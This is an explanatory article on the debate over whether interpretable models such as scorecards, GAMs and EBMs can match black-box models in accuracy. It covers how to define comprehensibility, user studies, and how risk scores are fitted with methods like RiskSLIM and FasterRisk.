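# Can interpretable models match deep learning on real applications, and how to compare them fairly

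## The dispute and its terms

In machine learning, a computer fits a prediction rule to past cases instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and American courts use them to estimate who is likely to be arrested again. Some of the rules fit on an index card, while others contain millions of numbers, and not even the people who built them can follow how they reach a prediction. Researchers disagree about whether the unreadable rules predict better, and about how much it would matter if they did.

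### A loan and the vocabulary

A bank might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record is a row, with columns for the borrower's income, existing debt, years in the same job and missed payments, and a last column showing whether the borrower defaulted. This is called tabular data because it is arranged in a table, and every column means something by itself. A model is a rule that uses all the columns but the last to produce a number, here a probability of default. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs fit the known outcomes. A deep network, for example, passes the columns through many layers of simple units. It is trained by gradient descent, which changes the strength of the connections between units in small steps, each of which lowers the error a little.

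Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. For a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, the main one is depth, the maximum number of questions in a row. A tree of depth 2 is probably too crude, while one of depth 30 will memorise individual borrowers, including accidents in their records that will never recur. To find a good depth, the bank trains trees of different depths on 6,000 of its loans (the training set), compares them on another 2,000 (the validation set), and scores the best one once on the last 2,000 (the test set). The test set has to stay untouched until then because, if the bank tries fifty settings, the best one's validation score will be partly due to luck, and only fresh data will show how much.

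Accuracy, the share of loans the model gets right, is misleading when defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time but identifies no defaulters. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters get risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three borrowers who repaid get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a borrower who repaid, and the model orders five of them correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Writers on the dispute tend to use "accuracy" loosely for any score of this kind.

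A benchmark is one or more shared datasets with a fixed task and scoring method, on which different teams can compare their models. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher Mayo (2022) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman on the one assumption behind this approach, which is that the cases all come independently from the same unknown distribution. For the bank, that means next year's applicants resemble last year's. A recession would break the assumption, and the test score would not show it.

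### Readable models and explained black boxes

Suppose the bank's model is a scorecard. An applicant gets two points for each missed payment in the past year, one point if debts exceed half of annual income, and minus one for more than five years in the same job. The bank refuses anyone with three points or more. A loan officer can work this out with a pencil, and an applicant can dispute it line by line. The scorecard is an interpretable model, because what a person reads is the very thing the model computes. (How to test whether people really follow such a model is a separate problem.)

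In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. A network with millions of connection strengths is too complicated to follow. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to her to be secret but not too complicated. Its documentation suggests a formula that people could read if the company published it.

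A bank that uses a black box to make decisions can add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after each decision. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and the average predicted risk and divides it among the columns (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*). The applicant might learn that missed payments added twelve percentage points and income took off three.

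Rudin's objection to this arrangement is partly logical. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the bank could discard the box and use the explanation. The match must therefore fail somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, without anyone knowing which. Even when the outputs agree, the reasons may differ. Criminal history correlates with race in the American data, so a second model could reproduce a reoffending score by using race even if the original did not. The logical argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. SHAP is not meant to replace the model, so Rudin's other objection, that explanations often leave out too much to show what the box is doing, fits it better.

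Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they can still help. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it most. They also cite studies in which explanations made such teams perform worse. When the explanations do help, they serve as hints and don't make the model itself understandable.

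### Who holds what

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a research programme on explainable AI. In a passage quoted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive performance and explainability. It said that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that decision trees are explainable but less accurate. A chart in the announcement showed performance falling smoothly as explainability rose.

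Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth, and the chart is her main example. It is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Drawing it properly would require choosing which algorithms to plot, and she asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. The chart also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas in real projects analysts look at the first results, find and repair faults in the data, and fit the model again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and the large gains came from reading the models and reprocessing the records. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, she recalls the power company's staff noticing that a model relied on the number of neutral cables, which made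 no sense to them. The cause was a flaw in the database. This is one project as described by a participant, but it shows that ordinary benchmarks cannot measure this advantage of readable models, because they keep the data fixed.

Her own claim is more qualified than the word "myth" suggests. She writes that when data are structured and the columns are meaningful, there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones after preprocessing. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but says she has not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

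Rich Caruana, another computer scientist who builds readable models, writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* that machine learning often requires a choice between accuracy and intelligibility. Deep networks and large collections of trees are usually the most accurate, while small trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) are the most intelligible. He treats this as an engineering problem, and his answer is the generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve per input so that a person can inspect and correct each curve. His AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, presents these models as an important step forward, though not a perfect one, and suggests using them to find and remove what a model has learned from race or gender. Caruana's claim that a trade-off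 *often* arises is compatible with Rudin's denial that it *necessarily* does.

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, disputed the need for interpretability itself in a debate on 7 December 2017 at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach, California. The debate was part of a symposium that Caruana had helped to organise, whose proceedings are *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). NIPS's programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), names the speakers. By listeners' accounts, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what counts in the end, as with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anybody knew how it worked. Caruana replied that some faults in the testing can be found only when people can read the model, and cited a pneumonia model that had learned a dangerous pattern from hospital records. LeCun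 made a similar argument that week about the lack of theory behind deep learning. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

LeCun and Rudin disagree mainly about whether testing a model can catch the flaws that reading it would catch. A test set drawn from the same records as the training set contains the same flaws, so a false pattern that improves predictions on one will improve them on the other. LeCun's position therefore requires trials in new places and on new people. Mayo quotes two groups of medical researchers who ask for such trials rather than explanations, and she agrees with them where the trials are feasible. She also describes a failure that gives Rudin's side reason not to be complacent, because she doubts that the model involved was a black box. Doctors at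 Duke University used it to choose chemotherapy for breast-cancer patients before anyone had validated it properly, and it failed badly.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a blunt case for performance in a Twitter post of 20 February 2020, which *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reproduces. He imagined a cancer patient choosing between an unexplainable AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% rate, and asked whether the reader would want the AI to be illegal. The researcher Kate Crawford answered that it matters who is in the 10% the AI fails to cure, since a system trained mostly on white men might fail women and Black patients more often. Mayo adds that the human surgeon may be getting the hardest cases. The example also leaves out a readable machine that cures 90%, so it addresses whether performance can outweigh readability but not whether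 readability reduces performance.

Stephen Grossberg, who developed the adaptive resonance theory (ART) family of neural networks, argues that deep networks are unexplainable and also prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means they lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on new data. A single score on one test set cannot measure this forgetting.

### Three claims that sound alike

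The claim that "interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

It can mean that no trade-off is necessary in principle. The readable models are a subset of all models, so for any fixed task:

lowest error of any model ≤ lowest error of any readable model

A trade-off exists only where the left side is strictly smaller. The inequality also allows the two sides to be equal, and one well-established tie is enough to refute the claim that a trade-off is necessary. In practice, no algorithm is sure to find these ideal minima, so they don't determine which model will perform better. With limited data, a flexible model may memorise noise that a constrained one cannot, and the constrained one may then predict better. Rudin gives a reason to expect ties to be common. Limited data usually leave a large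 set of models nearly as good as the best one (the Rashomon set), and the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. She presents this as a conjecture and warns that the readable model may be hard to find.

The second meaning is that nobody finds a trade-off on tabular data. This is a generalisation from experience, so it is only as good as the comparisons behind it. Rudin observes that tuning a single algorithm can change its score by more than the difference between algorithms, and that publishing habits encourage researchers to tune their own method well and competing methods badly. Her criticism is aimed at people who report large gains for complex methods, but people promoting interpretable methods face the same temptation.

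The strongest version of the claim is that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on any data, including images, sound and text. Rudin's position is slightly weaker. A pixel, unlike a borrower's income, means nothing alone, so a model has to learn a representation made up of intermediate features such as edges, textures and parts of objects. She grants that deep learning has major performance gains on such data and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but claims that some forms of interpretability can be built into the network without losing accuracy. Her group adds a layer that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, so that the network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the originals, and later told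 Quanta Magazine that the approach had lost no performance on computer vision benchmarks. But a person can read only the comparison, and the layers that determine what counts as a resemblance are as opaque as before. Whether the strongest claim holds therefore depends on how much of a model has to be readable.

### What hangs on the answer

If an interpretable model predicts equally well, a lender has little justification to offer a refused applicant for using a black box instead. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, black boxes should not be used where an interpretable model performs at the same level. Her weaker alternative would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Mayo finds the first idea interesting and notes that someone would have to specify how to demonstrate accuracy and reliability.

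The remaining arguments for black-box models would then be mostly about cost and profit. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, and that a company can hardly charge per prediction for a formula that fits on a page. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 paper on medicine, likewise argues that researchers short of time and money fall back on black boxes because they train faster.

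Black box models can also harm individuals. Rudin writes in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Staff enter 137 factors by hand for each score. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake per score is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. A prisoner could check for mistakes himself if the score came from a three-line rule.

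If an interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one, the moral argument can favour the opaque one. The philosopher Alex John London, to whom Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond, holds that any preference for less accurate models puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simple models, without assurance of some offsetting benefit, is "a lethal prejudice". He argues that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain, such as lithium, and that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why. Hinton makes a related point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, which is that people cannot explain how they recognise a handwritten digit either. London's view has some public support. In a study with citizens' juries, participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other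 settings.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because the benefit depends on how clinicians use it. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people reject algorithms that outperform them, and do so more when they are experts, when they have seen the algorithm err and when they find it opaque. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a doctor alone is right in 80% of cases. If she follows a 95% accurate black box in a random half of them, she is right in 87.5% overall. If she trusts a readable model that is 92% accurate and always follows it, she is right in 92%. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that some clinicians only want a model to point to the suspicious region of an image, which doesn't require top accuracy, and that if Rudin is right, interpretable models may sacrifice little accuracy anyway. They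 do not want to ban black boxes, but they object to a blanket preference for accuracy, which they think could itself be a lethal prejudice.

This shows that a less accurate model *can* do more good, though not how often, and that is enough to refute a blanket rule. They give no figure for how much accuracy a hospital should be willing to lose. The reply also gets weaker as the clinician has less to do. A machine that operates alone, like Hinton's surgeon, has no doctor to ignore its advice, so most of the argument from aversion no longer applies.

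## What counts as a comprehensible model

Before training anything, a team comparing readable models with black boxes has to write down which models it will accept as readable. Otherwise, either side can choose a definition that favours its view. A sceptic can insist on a decision tree with four leaves (end points), which will probably predict badly, and an enthusiast can accept any tree, even one with thousands of leaves that nobody could follow.

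### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. The bank's three-line scorecard is an example. Lipton points out that the term could refer to the size of the whole model or only to the work behind one prediction, and for a tree these differ greatly. A tree of depth 6 applies at most six tests to any one borrower, but it can contain 63 tests in total (2^6 − 1).

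A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step makes sense separately. For example, a reader can understand a GAM's curve for income on its own, even if the model has 40 curves, too many to add up mentally. The inputs must be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed columns. Lipton also warns that weights can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

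*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single best solution, and Lipton notes that there is no such guarantee for deep learning. But this guarantee also holds for a linear model with 10,000 inputs, even though no one could read it.

Published comparisons accept different senses of comprehensibility. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) label trees as simulatable and EBMs as decomposable. They also include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, solely for its algorithmic transparency. To check one of its predictions by hand, a person would have to compare the new case with every stored one. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) judged interpretability themselves by examining the models' plots,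 which is a reasonable start but doesn't show what other readers would understand.

### Where the usual labels fail

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives an example from lending. Its method predicts default with a single equation that raises each input to a separate power and multiplies the results. Trained on loan records, the method produced a product of 42 inputs, which a loan officer could see in full but do very little with.

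GAMs have a similar problem. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that a tree can explain a single case with one path, while a GAM needs all its curves. EBMs usually also include two-input terms, which readers see as heat maps. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), EBMs fitted to 24 datasets had about 15 of these terms on average. One EBM had 40 and was no more accurate than without them.

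For hourly bicycle rentals, the terms cut the typical error from 100 bicycles to 55. But they also spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps. Between 8 and 10 a.m. on a working day, predicted rentals fall by 257 to 430 for most rows of the data, depending on the other inputs. The same paper proposes a model that replaces heat maps with several curves per input, such as one for working days and one for days off. In its user study, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly from these curves and 34% from an EBM-style model's heat maps. Participants always saw the curves first, and the study's designers were testing their own method, so the difference may be exaggerated. Still, participants who called themselves advanced or expert answered only 31% of questions correctly with the heat maps.

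Averaging several tuned EBMs raises the score a little. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, it raised the AUC on one diabetes dataset from 0.662 to 0.665. Whether the average is still readable depends on what the software averages. An EBM adds up its curves as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), then converts the total to a probability. If the software averages the log-odds, ten income curves become one average income curve. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes even a single EBM's curves as ensembles of many trees.

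If the software averages the final probabilities instead, the result is no longer a sum of curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A adds 4 to the log-odds for a missed payment and does not use income, while model B adds 4 for a low income and does not use missed payments. Both start from log-odds of 0. If the log-odds are averaged, a missed payment adds 2 for everyone. If the probabilities are averaged, it adds 1.05 to the log-odds for a borrower with a good income and 2.95 for one with a low income, so no single curve can describe its effect. Two-input terms also make the combined model larger, because each model may use different pairs and the average has to include them all. An averaged EBM should therefore count as readable only if the log-odds are averaged and the combined model, with all its terms, stays within the size limit.

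### Counting size

Testing every candidate model on people would be impractical, so researchers measure the model's size instead. They count a tree's leaves or levels, a linear model's non-zero coefficients, or a GAM's terms. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes another measure for GAMs, the number of steps in their curves. In practice these curves are often step functions, and one with three steps is easier to understand than one with 200.

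These counts are useful within one family of models but not between families. A GAM with seven curves of five steps each has 35 numbers to read. A tree that gives exactly the same predictions could have 5^7, or 78,125, leaves. Billa and colleagues accept that they cannot compare interpretability objectively across families, and compare their methods mainly on performance.

Counts also don't capture the form of the model or who is reading it. Lumadjeng and colleagues cut their loan equation to seven inputs and showed it to people in four forms: the equation, a sentence saying which inputs should be high or low, a scorecard, and a plain tally of conditions. In every form, at least 92% of answers about the effect of a condition were right. But the 14 people from finance and risk mostly preferred the sentence, while the 20 AI researchers mostly preferred the scorecard or tally. The sample is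 small and these are stated preferences, but they suggest that researchers shouldn't choose the form for the people who will use the model.

### Experiments with people

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and then say what it would be after a small change to the input. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three hidden units. Of the participants, 930 gave usable answers.

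| Model | Worked out the output | Output after a change | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question. People beat chance at working out the neural network's output but not at predicting the effect of a change, so the network counts as comprehensible only if the standard leaves out the second task. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each prediction. With more operations, people took longer on all the models, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

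Other studies find that size affects speed more reliably than accuracy. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 people in total, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down without significantly changing their accuracy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed responses and lowered satisfaction.

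*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people and found no significant difference between trees of depth 2 and 3, or between three and six weights. Whether trees or weights worked better depended on the data. With the explanation in view, people predicted the AI's verdict on mushrooms correctly 79% of the time from a tree and 66% from weights. On wine quality, weights did better once the explanation was out of sight. The trees and weights were simplified copies of a neural network, not standalone models, but the reading task is much the same. A simple comprehension check had excluded another 300 people, so even these small models may be harder for the general public than the results suggest.

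None of these studies tests whether understanding a model helps people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the main design, the model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

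People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-input model were worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients. On ordinary flats, people followed the transparent two-input model no more closely than the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

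The researchers also tested whether people would correct a model's mistake. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they badly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth. The difference disappeared in the third, where participants wrote down their own price before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the flat was unusual. The researchers think the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they looked less closely at the flat.

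This is good evidence that showing people a model's workings does not by itself help them catch its errors. It is weaker evidence against Caruana's argument that reading a model exposes faults that testing misses. The participants were laypeople pricing one flat after another, whereas Caruana's argument is about experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it. The researchers themselves designed their trap by reading the model's coefficients, and they say a black box would have made this harder.

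### Readable curves that disagree

A GAM's curves show exactly what the model computes, but they may still misrepresent how the world works. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets. The best four had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, yet their curves often differed.

On the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, a GAM made of smooth curves (splines) showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a version of the EBM that favours few inputs showed almost none. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745. The sparse EBM could still be racially biased, because it could pick up the same pattern through inputs correlated with race. Its error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them. Limiting the number of inputs makes a model easier to read but may hide the bias that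 a reader is looking for.

In intensive-care records, the tree-based GAMs showed the risk of death dipping at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The spline GAM smoothed the dips away. Chang, Caruana and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs partly for this reason. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based GAMs still showed a jump at 225. A reader therefore can't tell from one plot whether a jump comes from the patients or the method. A simple precaution is to fit several kinds of GAM and distrust any pattern that only one shows.

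### Setting a limit and drawing the curve

Lumadjeng and colleagues decided in advance to use the equation with the fewest inputs that scored within 0.01 of the full equation on validation data. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes and would be about 0.10 here for random guessing. Cutting the inputs from 42 to seven lowered the score only from 0.886 to 0.885, but turning those seven into a scorecard lowered it to 0.329. The scorecard used only whether each input was above or below its median, and one trained from scratch would probably do better. Having fewer inputs also makes it easier to see that the equation relies on the interest received so far and the time since the last payment, which a lender cannot know when someone applies for a loan.

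Results like these are easier to judge when accuracy is plotted against model size than when it is reported for a single size. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes such plots for its own model. On census data about income, accuracy stayed at about 87% however many curves the model could use, and gradient-boosted trees did no better. On bicycle rentals, the typical error fell from 100 with one curve per input to 62 with up to four and 49 with up to 64, compared with 39 for the boosted trees. Keeping the model readable therefore didn't reduce accuracy on the income data, while on bicycle rentals the loss depends on how many curves people are willing to read.

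The people who will use a model should decide how complex it can be and still count as comprehensible. Suppose a bank wants a scorecard that its loan officers can check by hand. Before training anything, it gives the officers dummy scorecards of different lengths and requires them to work out at least 90% of the scores correctly. Then it trains a real scorecard of each length, along with a black box that reaches an AUC of 0.790 on the validation set. The numbers here are invented.

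| Lines on the scorecard | Scores officers got right | Validation AUC | Gap to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 0.741 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.768 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.781 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.786 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 61% | 0.788 | 0.002 |

A supporter of black boxes could report the three-line card and a gap of 0.049, while a supporter of scorecards could report the 20-line card and a gap of 0.002. The bank instead uses the officers' limit to choose the eight-line card, then compares it once with the black box on the test set. If the bank also considers trees or GAMs, it needs a separate curve and trial with the officers for each, because eight leaves or eight plotted curves don't take the same effort to read as eight lines.

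## The main comprehensible models and how they are fitted

A readable model can lose to a black box because readability lowers accuracy or because someone fitted it badly. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) used the same 4,601 e-mails to build several scorecards for recognising spam, each with at most five lines. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model, a common shortcut, produced a scorecard with an AUC of 0.620, while searching directly for the best scorecard produced one with an AUC of 0.928. A black box that beat the rounded scorecard would therefore have shown very little about how accurate scorecards can be.

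### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The total s is the log-odds of default, and b is its starting value. The software fits the model by searching for the weights with the lowest average loss. The loss for each loan is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the borrower defaulted and log(1 + e^s) if not. For example, a total of 3 means a predicted risk of 95%. The loss is then 0.05 if the borrower defaults and 3.05 if she repays, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The average loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can find its lowest point.

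With many columns, the weights start to fit accidents in the training data. Analysts therefore add a penalty to the loss:

γ × (α × sum of absolute weights + (1 − α) × sum of squared weights)

The absolute-value part of the penalty, known as the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the model. The squared part, known as ridge, shrinks large weights. The main hyperparameters are γ, the strength of the penalty, and α, the mix of the two parts. Ustun and Rudin tried 1,100 combinations of γ and α.

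Logistic regression gives the reader a list of weights. A weight of 0.7 on a missed payment about doubles the odds of default, because e^0.7 is about 2. With only the raw columns, the model can't represent a risk that is high for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers, or let a missed payment matter more for some borrowers than for others. Analysts can address the first limit by cutting age into bands and giving each band its own column, and the second by adding a column for the combination of features. A comparison that uses only the raw columns will underestimate what logistic regression can do.

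### Integer risk scores

A risk score, or scorecard, is a logistic regression with few variables and whole-number weights. In 1928 Ernest Burgess published a parole score for American prisoners that ran from 0 to 21. Doctors use CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke. A panel of experts chose its points. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke.

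Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, include a five-line score for loan defaults, based on data from the credit-scoring company FICO:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Months since latest credit enquiry ≤ −8 (the code for a missing value) | −4 |
| Months since latest credit enquiry ≤ 0 | 2 |
| Satisfactory credit accounts ≤ 12 | 2 |
| External credit rating ≤ 70 | 3 |
| External credit rating ≤ 79 | 3 |

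A borrower with a credit enquiry this month, 20 satisfactory accounts and a rating of 65 gets 2 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 8 points. The score comes with a conversion table, in which 8 points mean a 75.5% risk of default. The table's figures fit this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(points − 5) / 2.66))

If the borrower's rating were 74 instead of 65, she would have 5 points and a risk of 50%. If her rating were still 65 but she had no enquiry date on file, she would have 4 points and a risk of 40.7%, because the code for a missing value meets both enquiry conditions. Anyone who reads the card can see that a missing date lowers the predicted risk, and can ask why.

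The hard part is converting fractional weights to whole numbers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model with weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half the terms. A common remedy is to multiply all the weights by the same number before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. The rounded weights are then 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which roughly keeps their proportions. But this makes the totals about 3.4 times too large, and unless they are divided by the same number before the risk is computed, the probabilities will be far too close to 0 or 100%.

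Ustun and Rudin measured both problems. In the table below, calibration error is the average difference between the risk predicted for a score and the share of people with that score who had the outcome. Each card has at most five lines, each worth between −5 and 5 points.

| Data | Rounded: AUC, calibration error | Rescaled, then rounded | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.854, 2.6% |
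| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Spam | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.928, 11.7% |
| Response to a marketing call | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.760, 1.3% |

On the marketing data, rounding the final model set every weight to zero. The AUC doesn't show how much rescaling distorts the predicted risks, because it depends only on the order of the scores. On the breast-cancer data, the rescaled scorecard ranks patients slightly better than RiskSLIM's, but its predicted risks are off by 16 percentage points on average.

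RiskSLIM is Ustun and Rudin's method. It minimises the average loss plus a small penalty for each non-zero weight, and considers only whole-number weights. The income data have 36 columns, so there are about 38 billion possible five-line cards, even before choosing the starting value b. RiskSLIM can avoid checking them one by one because the loss is bowl-shaped. A flat plane that touches a bowl at one point lies below it everywhere else, so a collection of such planes forms a floor under the loss that is quick to compute. The software splits the possible cards into groups, such as those that give at least two points for being married. It discards a whole group if the group's floor is higher than the loss of the best card found so far, because no card in the group can be better.

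The optimality gap is the distance between the best card and the lowest remaining floor. A gap of zero means that no better card exists for the training data under the chosen limits. This is useful in a fair comparison, because a poor fit must then come from the limits or the data, not a careless search. The gap reached zero within 20 minutes on the breast-cancer data, but after that time it was still 9.7% on the income data and 27.8% on the spam data. Careful shortcuts can also do well. Ustun and Rudin rounded all 1,100 logistic regressions, adjusted each card point by point to lower its loss, and kept the best, which matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the income and marketing data.

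FasterRisk, from Liu and colleagues, gives up the proof of optimality in return for speed. It works in three steps:

1. It builds up a model with fractional weights one column at a time. At each size it keeps the ten best models, so an unlucky early choice doesn't decide the result.
2. It swaps single columns in and out of the best model to collect others that fit almost as well.
3. It multiplies each model's weights by up to 20 different numbers and rounds them one by one, choosing the order and direction that should raise the loss least. It then keeps the multiplier with the lowest loss and divides by it when computing the risk. In the loan score, this number is the 2.66.

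RiskSLIM hit the 15-minute time limit on the FICO data for every card longer than one line, while FasterRisk finishes within minutes. FasterRisk also had the higher test AUC on the six datasets in the main comparison. Part of its advantage comes from its multiplier, which allows many more possible cards and which RiskSLIM lacks. Rudin is an author of both methods, so this is a comparison within one research group.

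The settings that matter are the number of lines, the range of points and the available thresholds, such as "rating ≤ 70". FasterRisk's internal settings made little difference. A scorecard can't represent an effect that depends on another column unless someone adds a column that combines the two.

FasterRisk returns a collection of cards, which illustrates Rudin's point about the Rashomon set. On the breast-cancer data, the ten cards with the lowest training loss had test AUCs between 0.852 and 0.862. Some were the same card worded differently, such as "under 30: −5 points" and "30 or over: 5 points". Others used different columns, so a doctor could choose the card that makes the most medical sense, as long as she did so before seeing the test scores.

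### Generalized additive models and the EBM

In the loan score, the credit rating adds nothing above 79, three points from 71 to 79 and six points at 70 or below. This is a GAM curve with three steps. With its two-input terms included, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) has this formula:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, fᵢ is the curve for one input and fᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair. For loan defaults, the function g turns the probability into log-odds. For a quantity such as a price, g can leave the expected value unchanged. Suppose the baseline for loan defaults is −2.0 and, for one borrower, two missed payments add 1.2, income subtracts 0.4, and the combination of debts and age adds 0.3. The total is −0.9 in log-odds, or a 29% risk of default.

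An EBM learns its curves by boosting, which means adding many small trees that each correct some of the remaining error. Gradient-boosted trees do the same, but their trees can mix all the inputs, while each tree in an EBM may use only one, as *InterpretML* (2019) describes. The software fits a small tree to the current errors using only income and adds a tiny fraction of its correction to the income curve. Then it recomputes the errors, does the same with debt, and continues through all the columns, repeating the cycle many times. The trees for income add up to a single curve, so a reader never has to look at them.

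The fraction is called the learning rate. A small one splits the credit almost evenly between two columns that carry exactly the same information. If the model made the first column's whole correction at once, that column would get all the credit and the second column's curve would be flat. With a learning rate of 0.015, the first column removes 1.5% of the error, the second removes 1.5% of what is left, and so on, until they have 50.4% and 49.6% of the credit. The order of the columns therefore hardly matters, although a reader could still mistake the two half-sized effects for separate causes.

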